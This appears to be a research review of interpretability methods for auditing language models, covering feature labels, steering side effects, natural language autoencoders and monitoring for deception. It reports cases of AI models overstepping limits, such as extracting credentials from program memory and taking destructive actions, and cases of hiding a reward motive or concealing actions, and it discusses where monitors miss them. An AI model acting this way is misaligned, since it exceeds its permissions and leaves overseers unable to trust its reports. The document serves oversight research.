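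DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be inaccurate, or that lying may be spread over many features. The features may also represent deception as a topic, which a model doesn't need to represent when it lies in a game. The failure of steering is harder to interpret than the features' failure to activate, because other components may compensate or opposing effects may cancel out. The findings, which the researchers call preliminary, are still good evidence that searching for "deception" in a list of labels can lead an auditor to features that don't activate during an obvious lie. They don't show how often this happens, or whether features chosen using contrasting texts would do better.

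In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested feature descriptions more generally. They repeated Anthropic's early demonstrations using Llama-3.1-8B and public sparse autoencoders. Basic feature extraction and steering worked, but the effects of steering depended on the layer, strength and context. Some features activated in unexpected places, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart.

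They set two conditions for saying that a feature represents a human concept: the feature must be active when the concept appears in the input, and changing the feature must change how the concept appears in the output. Automatic labels are based only on the first condition, so researchers use steering to confirm them. They also hope to use steering to make models safer. If steering is fragile, a failed test may mean that the label is wrong or only that the researcher chose a bad layer or strength. This ambiguity also affects the results on lying.

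A simpler task better shows what a monitor built on a few features could miss. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 Small's activations at the end of IOI sentences, using a pool of 16 names. Some of the learned features were strongly active when one particular name was the right answer. Removing such a feature lowered the model's preference for its name by about 0.7 logits, compared with an average lead of 3.73 for the right name. With fifteen of these features removed together, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts. The model hardly needed these features, though an auditor might have thought them essential because they distinguish names so sharply.

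The fifteen features explained only 31% of the variation in the activations, while the whole dictionary explained 99.7%. Among the features tied to names, those that distinguished names most sharply tended to have less effect on the answer (a correlation of −0.56). Munigety also tested unfamiliar content words, new names and reworded prompts, and found that the features' pattern of activity could stay the same while their effect on the answer fell substantially. Name mover head 9.9, by contrast, had almost the same effect on reworded prompts as on the original ones. A monitor could therefore give the usual readings for a feature that now has little effect on the answer.

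That may not matter for detection alone, because a feature can be an excellent indicator of an answer without causing it. In a cost calculation, Munigety assumed that the model makes 20 errors per 1,000 queries, that each missed error costs $50 and that each false alarm costs $0.42. The best monitor reduced the expected cost from $1,000 to $8.96. At $50 per miss, that is fewer than 0.2 missed errors out of 20, so the monitor must have caught over 99% of them. But the error rate is hypothetical, since GPT-2 Small made no errors in the paper's test batch, and it is much easier to define which name is right than what counts as deception. The paper also repeats a wrong label by calling head 10.7, the copy suppressor, a "backup head".

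### What else steering changes

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early study of side effects, on Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers steered 29 features related to social bias and politics, and gave the model multiple-choice tests at each strength. Strengths between −5 and 5 left its general knowledge mostly intact. The table shows how scores changed as the researchers raised the strength across this range:

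| Feature | Effect that the label suggests | Other effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score rose by 10% | Age bias score rose by 13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers rose by 50% | Anti-immigration answers rose by 21.6% |

A feature specifically about immigration changed answers about immigration by only 3.9%, less than the abortion feature did. The direction of an effect was not always obvious either. Turning up "gender bias awareness" raised the bias score, though someone might do it to make the model fairer.

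The researchers had chosen features based on the contexts that activate them, and concluded that these contexts don't reliably predict how a feature affects the output. This supports the premise that labels rest on narrow evidence. It is weaker evidence that features have hidden roles, because people who oppose abortion also tend to hold certain views on immigration. A feature for a broader political outlook could affect answers on both topics while playing only one role, and its label would be too narrow. In a limited comparison, instructions in the prompt had similar side effects, so the problem isn't specific to features. Two features, for neutrality and for multiple perspectives, lowered bias scores in all nine categories tested, so side effects can also be beneficial.

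In one episode, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview lacked the credentials for a task and tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at the time. Turning the feature down made the model do the task by ordinary means, without considering the memory search. Turning it up also made the search less common, because the model began to refuse the task as unsafe. In some other episodes, a moderate increase made the bad action more common, and a larger one led to refusal.

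Anthropic thinks that such a feature carries both the idea of the action and a negative judgement of it, with the idea becoming more available to the model at low strength and the judgement dominating at high strength. The ten emotion directions most similar to this feature all have negative associations, such as "disgusted" and "enraged", but the similarity is small. The closest have a cosine of 0.13 with the feature, so each accounts for less than 2% of its direction (0.13² ≈ 0.017). The steering results are better evidence of a double effect, and they are the strongest evidence in any of these audits that features have roles their labels leave out. An auditor who suppressed the feature to make the model safer might also make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

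The effects of individual features also often changed during post-training, so a steering result from one version of a model may not hold for the next, even if the same texts still activate the feature.

Emotion labels raise a similar problem. Anthropic found that steering an early version of Mythos Preview towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that these directions may instead track the model's situation, such as having a clear path or running out of options. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction built from emotional stories would partly match them. A monitor for desperation could then miss dangerous situations that don't have an emotional name.

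Peiris proposes applying the emotion directions to two episodes in which the model concealed what it had done. For these episodes, the system card reports only labelled features and verbal descriptions. If activity along the emotion directions didn't change while features for concealment were active, emotion monitoring would have missed the behaviour. That result wouldn't settle what the emotion directions represent, because emotions could drive some kinds of misbehaviour and have no part in concealment.

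### Labels as hypotheses

Many researchers who use labels would say that a label is only a hypothesis, which other methods should check. This challenges the premise that auditors treat a feature's activity as a sign of the named behaviour. It fairly describes Anthropic's better cases, such as the blocked permissions setting, where a second method changed the interpretation. Checking is good at catching false alarms but bad at catching missed behaviour, because an inactive feature gives auditors no hypothesis to check. It also requires methods that don't share the label's weaknesses, so looking at the feature's top examples again is not enough.

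Another reply to the premise that labels rest on narrow evidence is that auditors can do without labels. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, then compared feature activity on the prompts that led to trades with activity on those that led to refusals. Plots of the activity separated the two groups, even with a dictionary of unlabelled features.

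The result is limited evidence for lie detection, because the groups differ in whether the model traded, not in whether it lied. In a second dictionary, which did have labels, the features that best separated the groups had names such as "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns". These names describe the subject of the prompts, so a detector built on this activity might fail on deception about other subjects. Training a detector also requires examples that someone has already sorted into good and bad behaviour, which moves the labelling problem from the features to the examples, where it is easier to see.

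### Descriptions of single activations

A feature's label is meant to hold wherever the feature is active. A natural language autoencoder instead describes one activation at a time, in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards them for a close match:

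loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The trained versions recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations. The loss does not require the descriptions to be readable or true, so the researchers first trained both copies on text summaries and then penalised drift from readable language. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction, which suggests the information is in their meaning rather than in a hidden code.

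The method addresses the premises about narrow evidence and about missing roles. Its description can change with the context, so an auditor doesn't need one phrase that covers everything a component does. The description can also include ideas that no feature represents, as with the grader in Mythos Preview.

In one test, the instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, but the description of one activation did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at that token. The model then gave more odd numbers than it did after a random change, which is good evidence that the description had captured something the model uses. In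 another test, editing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

The main weakness is that the verbaliser often generates false claims about the text the model has processed, and further training didn't reduce the rate. Broad themes are more reliable than specific details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens. But the researchers could check these patterns only for claims about the text, because there is no record of what the model "believed". The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it might infer from an activation that a scenario looks like a test when the original model had not made that inference.

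Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this application indirectly, by varying how likely the model should be to suspect a test. Descriptions mentioned tests more often on safety evaluations than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the scenarios more realistic. The researchers checked descriptions for 50 tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if any description mentioned a test in the relevant way. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions met this criterion, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Features labelled "deception" give the same kind of false alarm when a model reads about deception.

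### Successful audits

The last reply does not dispute the premises but questions how much harm follows from them, since audits have succeeded despite imperfect labels and descriptions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations referred to the other language long before the model wrote any of it, as if the model had guessed the user's native language from slight cues. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found it. Some prompts had been translated into English while their responses remained in the original language. The descriptions got various details wrong, but they pointed to the right data.

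Labelled features have had a similar success. Researchers rigged a code execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of the model's internal activity included references to deception, which an auditor could have taken as evidence of a plan to deceive, but these appeared only as the model gave its answer. An attribution graph traced the answer to "ends with 91" features that were already active when the model read the question, and showed that they outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. These simple labels helped to explain the behaviour, while the references to deception would have been misleading on their own.

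These cases are more reassuring about false alarms than about misses. They began with behaviour that somebody had already noticed, so the labels and descriptions only had to help explain it. The monitoring of Mythos Preview's training did find new episodes, but the share it caught is unknown without a count of the bad transcripts it missed.

Researchers can measure misses by giving a model a known flaw and asking auditors who don't know about it to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a deliberately misaligned model and AI agents as the auditors. Agents with access to the descriptions found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the training data. One model with one planted flaw is a small sample, so a similar test for labelled features would need many flaws, including some that no label on the auditors' list describes. It would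 also need honest transcripts on the same subjects to measure false alarms.
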